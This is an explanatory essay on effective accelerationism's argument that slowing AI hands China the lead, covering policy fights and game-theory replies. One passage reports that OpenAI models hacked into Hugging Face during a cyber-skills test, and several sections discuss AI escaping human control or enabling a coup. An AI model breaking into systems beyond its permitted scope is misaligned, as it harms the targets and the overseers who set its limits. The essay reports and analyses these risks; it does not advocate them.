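# Effective accelerationist arguments about the US–China AI race

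## What effective accelerationism is and where the argument about China came from

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose members want AI to advance as fast as possible and oppose most attempts to regulate it. It began on Twitter in 2022. One of its main arguments is that if the United States slows its AI companies down, through regulation, a halt to new models or limits on computing power, an authoritarian China will take the lead, and that this would be worse than anything the slowdown might prevent. This claim, the China argument, predates e/acc. Mark Zuckerberg made a version of it to the US Senate in 2018, and several of the people who now press it hardest in Washington come from outside the movement.

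### The movement and its beliefs

The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) was a joke about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI catastrophe. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist then working at Google's parent company, had opened an anonymous account as "Beff Jezos". He joined a few other pseudonymous users who talked in Twitter's live audio rooms, sometimes at three or four in the morning with ten people listening. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he recalled in early 2023, in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The movement launched publicly in May 2022 with a tweet, "Introducing effective accelerationism". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the replies were a mixture of approval,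 criticism and people asking what e/acc was. Verdon stayed anonymous until December 2023, when, as Fortune (2023) reported, Forbes identified him as the man behind the account and the founder of Extropic, an AI hardware startup.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published in July 2022 by Verdon and a co-author who writes as bayeslord, is the nearest thing the movement has to a founding document. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up that energy better. From this they infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures ever more free energy. They see life, evolution and intelligence as successive instances of this tendency. They also include capitalism, which they call a form of intelligence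 because competition among firms moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.

The two authors base their case against regulation on biology. Fisher's theorem of natural selection, as they use it, states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation reduces this variance and so slows adaptation. In their view, growth and competition are therefore good in themselves, and anyone who tries to steer technology from above is working against the "will of the universe". They add that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

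This argument leaves an obvious gap between what physics favours and what anyone ought to want. A reader commenting under the post illustrated it with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her body's nutrients will be useful to the ecosystem. Jezos and bayeslord ask for faith in the process, which is a weak answer. Fisher's theorem doesn't close the gap either, since "fitness" in it means reproductive success, and nothing guarantees that the AI systems or companies that multiply fastest will do people the most good.

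Verdon also makes a more practical case that does not depend on thermodynamics. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He argued that a business liable for its product will not build it on an unreliable model, so the market will select for safe ones. Fridman read out four recommendations from a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. One was that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon thought this "very arbitrary", but he expected outside auditors to appear anyway because customers would want proof of reliability. He opposed close ties between government and the largest companies, which he feared would lead to a cartel with a monopoly on AI. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and bad faith,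 Verdon replied that this is why free speech matters. A harder problem is that customers' caution protects only the customers. Businesses would consider harm to everyone else only because of liability, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

People who want to slow AI down are, in the movement's slang, "decels" or "doomers". The term "decel" implies a theory about their motive. Verdon holds that a fast-changing system is hard to control, so people who ask to slow it down really want control. In the 2023 conversation, bayeslord traced the worry to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could destroy civilisation, which bayeslord summarised, loosely by his own admission, as recommending worldwide surveillance and a world government.

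China first appears in e/acc writing as an example of centralized control. Jezos and bayeslord mention a "CCP-style panopticon" (CCP being the Chinese Communist Party) as an example of near-total observation that would still fail to steer a complex society. In 2023, Verdon used China's Covid policy to make the same point, contrasting a single approach for the whole country with the fifty that American states could try. In these arguments, China illustrates what the decels would build at home. The founding notes do not mention an American lead or a race. Verdon later added the argument that slowing down serves America's adversaries.

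By then the movement had wealthy supporters. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), joined the early 2023 conversation, described himself as an "un-ironic accelerationist" and said he wasn't sure he qualified as e/acc. He argued that the trouble since the 1970s had been too little growth, and that politics turns nasty when there is nothing new to share out. When he asked whether that was e/acc, Verdon told him he had nailed it. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who heads the startup incubator Y Combinator, later added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Andreessen also named Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). The connection has lasted, and in April 2026 a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) on its site, a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency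 network Ethereum, on whether anyone can or should steer AI.

### The race narrative before 2023

The China argument rests on a race narrative, which describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side will win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The article is openly critical of the narrative, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the policy research the article covers. According to the New Yorker, also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions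 in public money to keep up, and one official concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

Technology companies soon began using the story to argue against government intervention in their business as well. Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the law restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. A press photographer captured his notes, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the reply he had prepared in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". His deputy Sheryl Sandberg said in 2019 that people worried about American tech giants also realised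 that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". Within about two years Chinese regulators were pursuing Alibaba and Tencent under antitrust law, but the American industry continued to use the argument. In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper calling a set of antitrust bills a threat to national security, and twelve former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations with links to, or money from, the big technology companies.

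That is already the China argument in full, with antitrust and privacy law in the place that AI safety law would later take.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence drew a different lesson from the same rivalry, that the state should do more. Congress had set up the commission, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report of 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and called for more federal research money, much higher Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It also listed the concentration of the AI industry in a few large firms as a threat to American competitiveness, nearly the opposite of what Zuckerberg had in his notes. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its executive director carried on its work through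 a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

The most consequential American measure in the race came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and this computing power is usually called compute. Verdon has complained that nearly everything depends on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and the lithography machines of one company, ASML. He sees this as a weakness, but it also makes export controls possible, since a government with influence over a few firms can restrict what a rival can buy. According to WIRED, as relayed by Transformer, one of the officials behind the rules was Jason Matheny, who had worked for Schmidt's commission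 and, before that, had studied risks of human extinction at Oxford, the kind of concern that e/acc was founded to mock.

Governments can also use compute to regulate AI domestically. Because regulators can count the calculations that go into a model before anyone knows what it can do, lawmakers have used compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, above which developers had to report to the government; President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Such thresholds are meant to cover only frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Neither thresholds nor export controls are completely effective. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, and a company that lacks the compute to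 match a stronger model can train its own on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

### Who makes the argument now

Press coverage tends to use "accelerationist" for anyone who talks about beating China. That runs together people who disagree about nearly everything else.

The self-described e/acc figures are Verdon, bayeslord, Andreessen, Tan and their followers. They would object to slowing AI development even if China did not exist, because they favor growth and markets and fear central control. Competition with China gives them another argument, which is useful because it persuades people who have no interest in the movement's ideas about entropy.

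The accelerationists in government and industry are allies of the movement who mostly share just its conclusion. David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the "All-In" podcast, spent the first year of Trump's second term as the White House "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's science council, where Andreessen also sits. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, summarises the programme Sacks helped to build as moving fast, clearing away regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz partner, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which wants to sell China more chips and calls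 the export controls "misguided". In September 2026, he interrupted an onstage interview at the All-In summit to take a call from Trump, who told a cheering audience that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei want the United States to stay ahead of China and also think that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. He then started a hedge fund that invests in much the same things. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that allied democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. By September 2026 his emphasis had shifted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still holds that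 declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, but adds that "building it too fast is reckless".

The split is clearest over what counts as winning. For Sacks, the United States wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and on that view selling chips to Chinese companies is better than pushing them to make their own. For Aschenbrenner and Amodei, winning means building the most powerful systems first, so every advanced chip that reaches China is a loss. Evidence about China therefore matters much more to some of these arguments than to others. Proof that Beijing is not racing towards AGI would badly damage Aschenbrenner's case but barely affect Verdon's.

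### Pausing and pacing

"Slowing down" can mean either a pause or pacing. A pause halts the development of more capable models. The best-known request for a pause, made in an open letter in March 2023, was for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve, without stopping.

The phrase comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They worried that AI systems would soon automate AI research itself, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They argued that every company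 and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, a description of the problem that accelerationists could fully accept.

Amodei turned the idea into a plan two months later. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators working inside the company would confirm that it was. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek terms with authoritarian states as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but he now argued that an extra year or two would be worthwhile. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday that September.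 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. He wants to keep the export controls while seeking an understanding with China on safety.

The China argument is much stronger against pausing than against pacing. If the United States paused alone for long enough, it would lose any lead, however large. Pacing would delay it by some number of months, and whether it could do that and keep its lead depends on how many months ahead it is and on whether China would slow down too.

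## The accelerationist argument that slowing down hands the lead to China

Accelerationists usually make the China argument in a sentence or two and leave most of its premises unstated. Written out in full, it has five:

1. The country that leads in AI gains economic and military power that lasts.
2. China is close behind the United States and will not slow down if the United States does.
3. A Chinese lead would strengthen authoritarian rule in China and spread it abroad.
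4. The proposed measure would cost American developers enough speed to put their lead at risk.
5. The danger from American AI built at full speed is smaller than the danger of losing to China.

If all five are true, the United States should reject the measure. How much the argument relies on each one depends on the measure.

### What the argument requires against different measures

Most AI regulation so far has required developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. An accelerationist who opposes such a law has to show that it would slow the companies down noticeably, and that is usually the hardest part of the argument. If a law delays a company by only a few days a year, the danger of a Chinese lead is little reason to oppose it.

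A pause slows development by definition, so accelerationists don't need to show that it would. Their argument then depends on how China would respond and how dangerous the models are. If China joined the pause on terms each side could check, the United States would stay about as far ahead as before. People who want a pause also tend to fear that AI will escape human control, and an uncontrollable AI would be no safer if an American developer built it. Accelerationists who warn about Chinese dominance must therefore also argue that losing control is unlikely.

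A compute limit would ban training runs above a certain size, whereas the thresholds in American law have only triggered duties. A ban would take away much of the benefit of America's better supply of advanced chips, so accelerationists have good reason to think it would hurt America's lead. How much it would hurt depends on where the limit is set. If Chinese companies lacked the chips to reach the limit, American companies could stay ahead by training right up to it. The gap would then shrink as Chinese companies got more chips, used compute more efficiently, or distilled American models.

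The comparison of dangers needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose a measure raises the chance that China takes the lead by $\Delta p$ and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by $\Delta q$. If $L$ is the harm from a Chinese lead and $C$ the harm from the catastrophe, the argument works only when

$$\Delta p \cdot L > \Delta q \cdot C.$$

If a Chinese lead would be ten times as bad as the catastrophe, and a testing law raises the chance of that lead by a tenth of a percentage point but cuts the chance of catastrophe by two points, the law's expected benefit is twice its expected harm. A person can therefore believe that losing to China is the worst possible outcome of AI and still support the law.

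### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of the argument in June 2023, at the end of his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He rejects four of five common fears about AI, accepting only that it will help bad people do bad things. "The single greatest risk of AI", he writes, "is that China wins global AI dominance". Andreessen says that China's rulers see AI purely as a way to control their population, and he expects them to export it wherever they build 5G networks, lend Belt and Road money or supply apps like TikTok. He proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", and wants American and Western AI to dominate everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself".

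The following month, he explained the mechanism on podcasts. Chinese companies already lead the world in AI security cameras, he said, and they can tell the president of another country that installing their equipment will make the population easier to control. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor* that he expected the result to be "a perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state" in many places at once.

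This account of how authoritarian control might spread is concrete, but it mostly concerns cameras and networks that China was already selling. A government doesn't need the world's most capable language model to track people in public, and China could keep selling it the equipment whether American companies trained their next model this year or next. Better models would presumably make such surveillance more thorough, but Andreessen would have to show that the extra control comes from China being first.

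He also has to show that the danger from American AI is small. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, quotes his main reason: AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive, and it is no more likely to kill you than your toaster is. Jacobs also finds extinction by AI implausible, but complains that the essay mostly calls the people who fear it a cult instead of answering them. The toaster is a poor comparison, because a chess program isn't alive either and still chooses moves that help it win.

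Accelerationists expect AI leadership to bring lasting power. In an episode of The a16z Show featuring Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, a speaker claims that America won the Industrial Revolution because it had superior technology, and that the entire world loses if America loses its edge now. But Britain industrialised first and America overtook it later, so an early lead in the most important technology of the age did not last.

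Andreessen has been frank about how well the argument works on officials. In July 2023 he told Joe Rogan that he could have two conversations about AI with the same person in Washington. In the first, the government hates technology companies and wants to damage them. Once China comes up, the same official wants American AI companies to succeed. "It's a completely different conversation," he said, as quoted in Mollman (2023), *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the same thing less admiringly to Transformer, saying "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

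Andreessen's language had hardened by June 2025, when he told the investor Jack Altman, Sam Altman's brother, that AI was "a two-horse race" and was shaping up to be the equivalent of the Cold War with the Soviet Union. Awesome Capital's *Andreessen 'Cold War' Warn* (2025) reports his fear of robots carrying Marxist ideology around the world. In February 2026, he said on The a16z Show that the world would run on either American AI or Chinese AI. This prediction leaves out the possibility that most countries will use both, as they do with phones.

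### Verdon's version, and where the two conflict

Guillaume Verdon made his version of the argument in two passages of his December 2023 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In these passages he spoke of "adversaries" and "near peer competitors" and did not name China.

In the first passage, Verdon says that foreign adversaries have amplified many of today's popular ideologies, a suggestion he calls "more conspiratorial". He thinks the wish to decelerate "serves our adversaries more than it serves us", whoever spreads it. His example is Germany, where green movements got nuclear power plants closed and, by his account, left the country dependent on Russia for oil. In the second passage, he replies to people who would keep AI secret because of competition with other countries. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that America's strength is its variety and adaptability, and that free markets find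 useful technologies much faster than central control does. By this argument, closing AI up for geopolitical reasons would throw away America's main advantage.

Verdon and Andreessen want nearly opposite things from the government. Verdon wants "separation of AI and state". Andreessen wants the private sector, the scientific establishment and "our governments in concert" to drive Western AI to dominance, although he says in the same essay that AI startups should receive no government assistance. A national campaign to beat China could easily create the government-backed cartel that Verdon fears. Andreessen opposes such a cartel too, but he doesn't explain how companies and government could work together on that scale without creating one.

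Andreessen and Verdon also disagree about what a good outcome looks like. Andreessen wants one side to win, while Verdon wants power spread widely enough to produce a "stable, adversarial equilibrium", with open-source models never far behind the leading companies. He thinks governments should compete too. Taken at face value, that is a reason to welcome a strong Chinese competitor. He could reply that a centralised state would suppress variety if it won, but then he would be objecting to dominance by any country, including America.

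Andreessen and Verdon both defend open models, the position that is hardest to reconcile with their argument about the race. Andreessen's essay calls for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever" and also demands that China not achieve superiority, yet a Chinese laboratory can download an open-weight model as easily as an American student can. Verdon does offer an answer, that openness speeds up America more than its rivals, but later evidence casts doubt on it. In October 2025 Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's own firm, said that open-source AI was "China's game right now" (Nolan, 2025). By July 2026 the contest was between mostly open Chinese models and mostly closed American ones, and American companies were asking Washington to act against Chinese distillation of their models, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

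### Germany's reactors and foreign influence

The German analogy is weaker than Verdon made it sound. Germany burns almost no oil to produce electricity, so closing reactors could not have made it dependent on Russian oil. Dependence on Russian gas is more plausible, since some power stations burn gas. But Germany had been buying Soviet gas since the 1970s, largely for heating and industry. After the government shut eight reactors following the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany generated less electricity from gas for several years, and coal and renewables replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, months after Russian pipeline gas had stopped arriving.

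Verdon has a point about 2022, when Germany badly needed to burn less gas and could have done so with more reactors running. A country can give up a technology for safety and regret it in a crisis. But Germany closed working plants for good, while a company that delays its next model by six months keeps all the models it has. The nearest AI parallel to buying Russian gas is American businesses building their products on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheaper, which they started doing with no slowdown in force.

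Verdon's suspicion that adversaries spread the wish to slow down has since become a talking point in Washington. In 2026 Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were coordinating to turn Americans against data centres. OpenAI did find a China-linked operation of this kind, which tried to exploit existing worries about energy prices and local effects. But the company found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", so there is little sign that the operation persuaded anyone to favour slowing down.

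### Biden's order and California's SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an early test of the argument because few rules could have been milder. Developers had to report their largest training runs and share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to continue. Biden's officials also did not think they were giving up on the race. According to Transformer, Axios reporters who interviewed his senior staff found that every background conversation came back to China.

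Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then defended the repeal by saying R1 showed that the race was very competitive. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 is good evidence that China was close behind, but it could not have been a reason for the repeal, which Trump had promised months earlier during his campaign. Sacks also gave no example of a model that the reporting duty had delayed.

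California's SB 1047 would have gone further. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, thresholds that no model on the market in 2024 was known to have reached. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take precautions against such harm and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers that failed to comply. Andreessen Horowitz paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that urged Californians to write to their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

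That warning was most plausible for open-weight models. A company cannot control what strangers do with a model it has published, so the threat of a lawsuit might have stopped American companies from publishing. The rest of the world would then have built on Chinese models. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the bill did not cause the Chinese lead in open-source AI that Midha described a year later.

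Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost and could miss smaller ones used in dangerous ways. This objection had little to do with China. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The fight over state laws

Once California and other states had shown that they would legislate, the industry's main aim became preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. The China argument then became that fifty sets of rules would slow companies down. A strict national law would solve that problem just as well as a lenient one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Verdon's praise for the variety that separate states allow.

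In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1, but the warnings about China continued. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website says that America is at serious risk of ceding its dominance to China unless Congress acts soon. In September 2025 the committee circulated *Will AI's Future be American?*, an article promoting the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies get federal rules waived or modified. *Will AI's Future be American?* presents the alternative to beating China as a world "where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion". This is Andreessen's account of a Chinese lead, now used to support regulatory waivers. The article doesn't say how much time the waivers would save.

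Trump took another route in December 2025, directing the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, another law requiring large developers to have safety plans and report incidents.

The 2026 proposals were more of a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would address complaints about a patchwork of state laws by overriding them, but would also give AI companies a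 legal duty of care and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. At the end of that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the November elections beyond a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from the world.

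The network first targeted Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) quotes the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, as saying that the act would "slow American progress and open the door for China". They did not explain how safety plans and incident reports from a few large companies would do that. The network also did not rely on the China argument to persuade voters. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) describes a $1 million advertisement that attacked Bores over his past work at the data company Palantir.

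Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, had spent about $15 million for him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Leading the Future did worse in November, losing all three competitive general-election races it entered, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, according to Kate Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Its Senate candidate in South Carolina was Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

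These results are weak evidence of what voters think of China. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose regardless of who backed them. Anger over data centres was also mostly about local matters such as electricity bills. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the network, did try the China argument on the public. It reportedly paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. But there is no sign that the argument changed voters' minds the way Andreessen says it changes officials' minds.

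Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and had Public First's support, is among the new members of Congress. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

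## Replies from safety researchers and governance scholars

Many people who want AI to slow down also fear a Chinese lead, but they disagree with accelerationists about what the United States would gain by being first to build a system far more capable than people. If nobody can control such a system, no country wins the race to build it. Whether that is a reason to stop depends on how large the danger is and how much one country can reduce it by stopping.

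### When racing pays

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back, leaving aside for now any danger from the AI itself. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the American one first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most people who make the China argument picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China is in the same position, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a typical version of the argument: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

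The payoffs change if the AI might escape control, which would lower both countries' payoffs by 20 whoever built it. The probability of escape is $p_1$ if one country races and $p_2$ if both do. A country that races alone can then expect $4 - 20p_1$, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint if $p_1$ is above 5%. Above that threshold, neither country gains by breaking a joint halt. Stopping while the other country races is harder to justify, because it gives a higher expected payoff only if $-20p_1 > 1 - 20p_2$, which means that $p_2$ must exceed $p_1$ by more than five percentage points.

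| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | US races alone | China races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% with one racer, 12% with two | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1.4 |
| 10% with one racer, 20% with two | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |

If the danger is 10% when one country races and 12% when both do, the United States does best to hold back if China does and race if China doesn't. If the danger is 10% with one country racing and 20% with both, the United States does best to hold back whatever China does, because withdrawing from a two-country race would halve the danger. So even a very large danger is no reason to stop alone if China would build the same system anyway and just as carelessly.

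Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks it already makes sense for an AI company to stop alone. In August 2026, soon after OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills, he wrote that it isn't rational for anyone at a frontier lab to work on making models more capable. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," he wrote, because the danger is great and each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop. He added that this conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Irving in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and is himself very worried about extinction, did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

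Irving was writing about people and companies. A researcher who quits OpenAI may well influence colleagues, but it is much less clear that an American halt would influence the Chinese government.

Game-theoretic studies of the race have reached mixed results. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a country's own interest. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven summarises the paper in *The Selfish Moratorium*, which leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more confident and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. *Equilibrium Strategies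 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026) at the think tank RAND, starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma and finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that each side's best policy is to sabotage the other.

Accelerationists can reply that the danger is small, as Andreessen does with his toaster comparison, which leaves the original prisoner's dilemma intact, or that the gain from winning is larger than the critics assume. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, another online essay, points out that rivals usually keep agreements because cheating today would lose them cooperation tomorrow. A country that builds superintelligence first might end the competition for good and never suffer that loss. This objection is serious, because if the payoff from racing alone is 10 instead of 4, a joint halt holds only when the danger exceeds 35%.

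### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford grant the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

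A decisive advantage over China would have to include the ability to defeat its nuclear deterrent. Chinese leaders who understood this would see an unfinished American project as a threat to their survival. They might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps by hacking, to waiting for the Americans to finish. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't grasp the stakes, didn't notice the project, or expected to win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the race argument's assumptions, the second is unlikely for a project of that size, and the third means that American victory is far from assured. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

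If America did finish, it would still have to control the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to fail. They observe that only a sudden leap in capability would give one country a decisive advantage, since rivals could match gradual progress, and that control is also hardest during a sudden leap. Even a perfectly obedient system would give whoever commanded it enormous power over other Americans and make a coup much easier, although the purpose of the race is to protect democracy.

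They conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does, as in the middle row of the table above. Their payoffs are 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. (This assumes their table lists the column player's payoff first, the only order that fits their text.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They infer that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and with those in the middle row above, a country would need to be about 38% confident.

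Katzke and Futerman also give an example that supports the case for racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. Avoiding this outcome requires an agreement that lowers the 20%, and each country must be able to verify that the other is complying.

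Checking whether a country is building superintelligence has probably become harder since Katzke and Futerman wrote. They argue that inspectors could distinguish such a project from ordinary AI because it would need huge data centres and would not yet be part of the wider economy. By 2026, however, the companies closest to automating AI research were selling closely related models to millions of customers. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering questions or training a successor model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

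"The Manhattan Trap" argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would be extremely dangerous. This objection applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing the paper quotes, because he expects superintelligence to bring military dominance. It mostly doesn't apply to David Sacks, who wants the world to buy American technology. But a country competing for market share can recover from a delay of a few months, so Sacks's goal makes the race much less urgent.

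### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Most of the 2026 dispute concerned measures milder than a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Some signatories went further than the statement did. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and another OpenAI researcher warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks.

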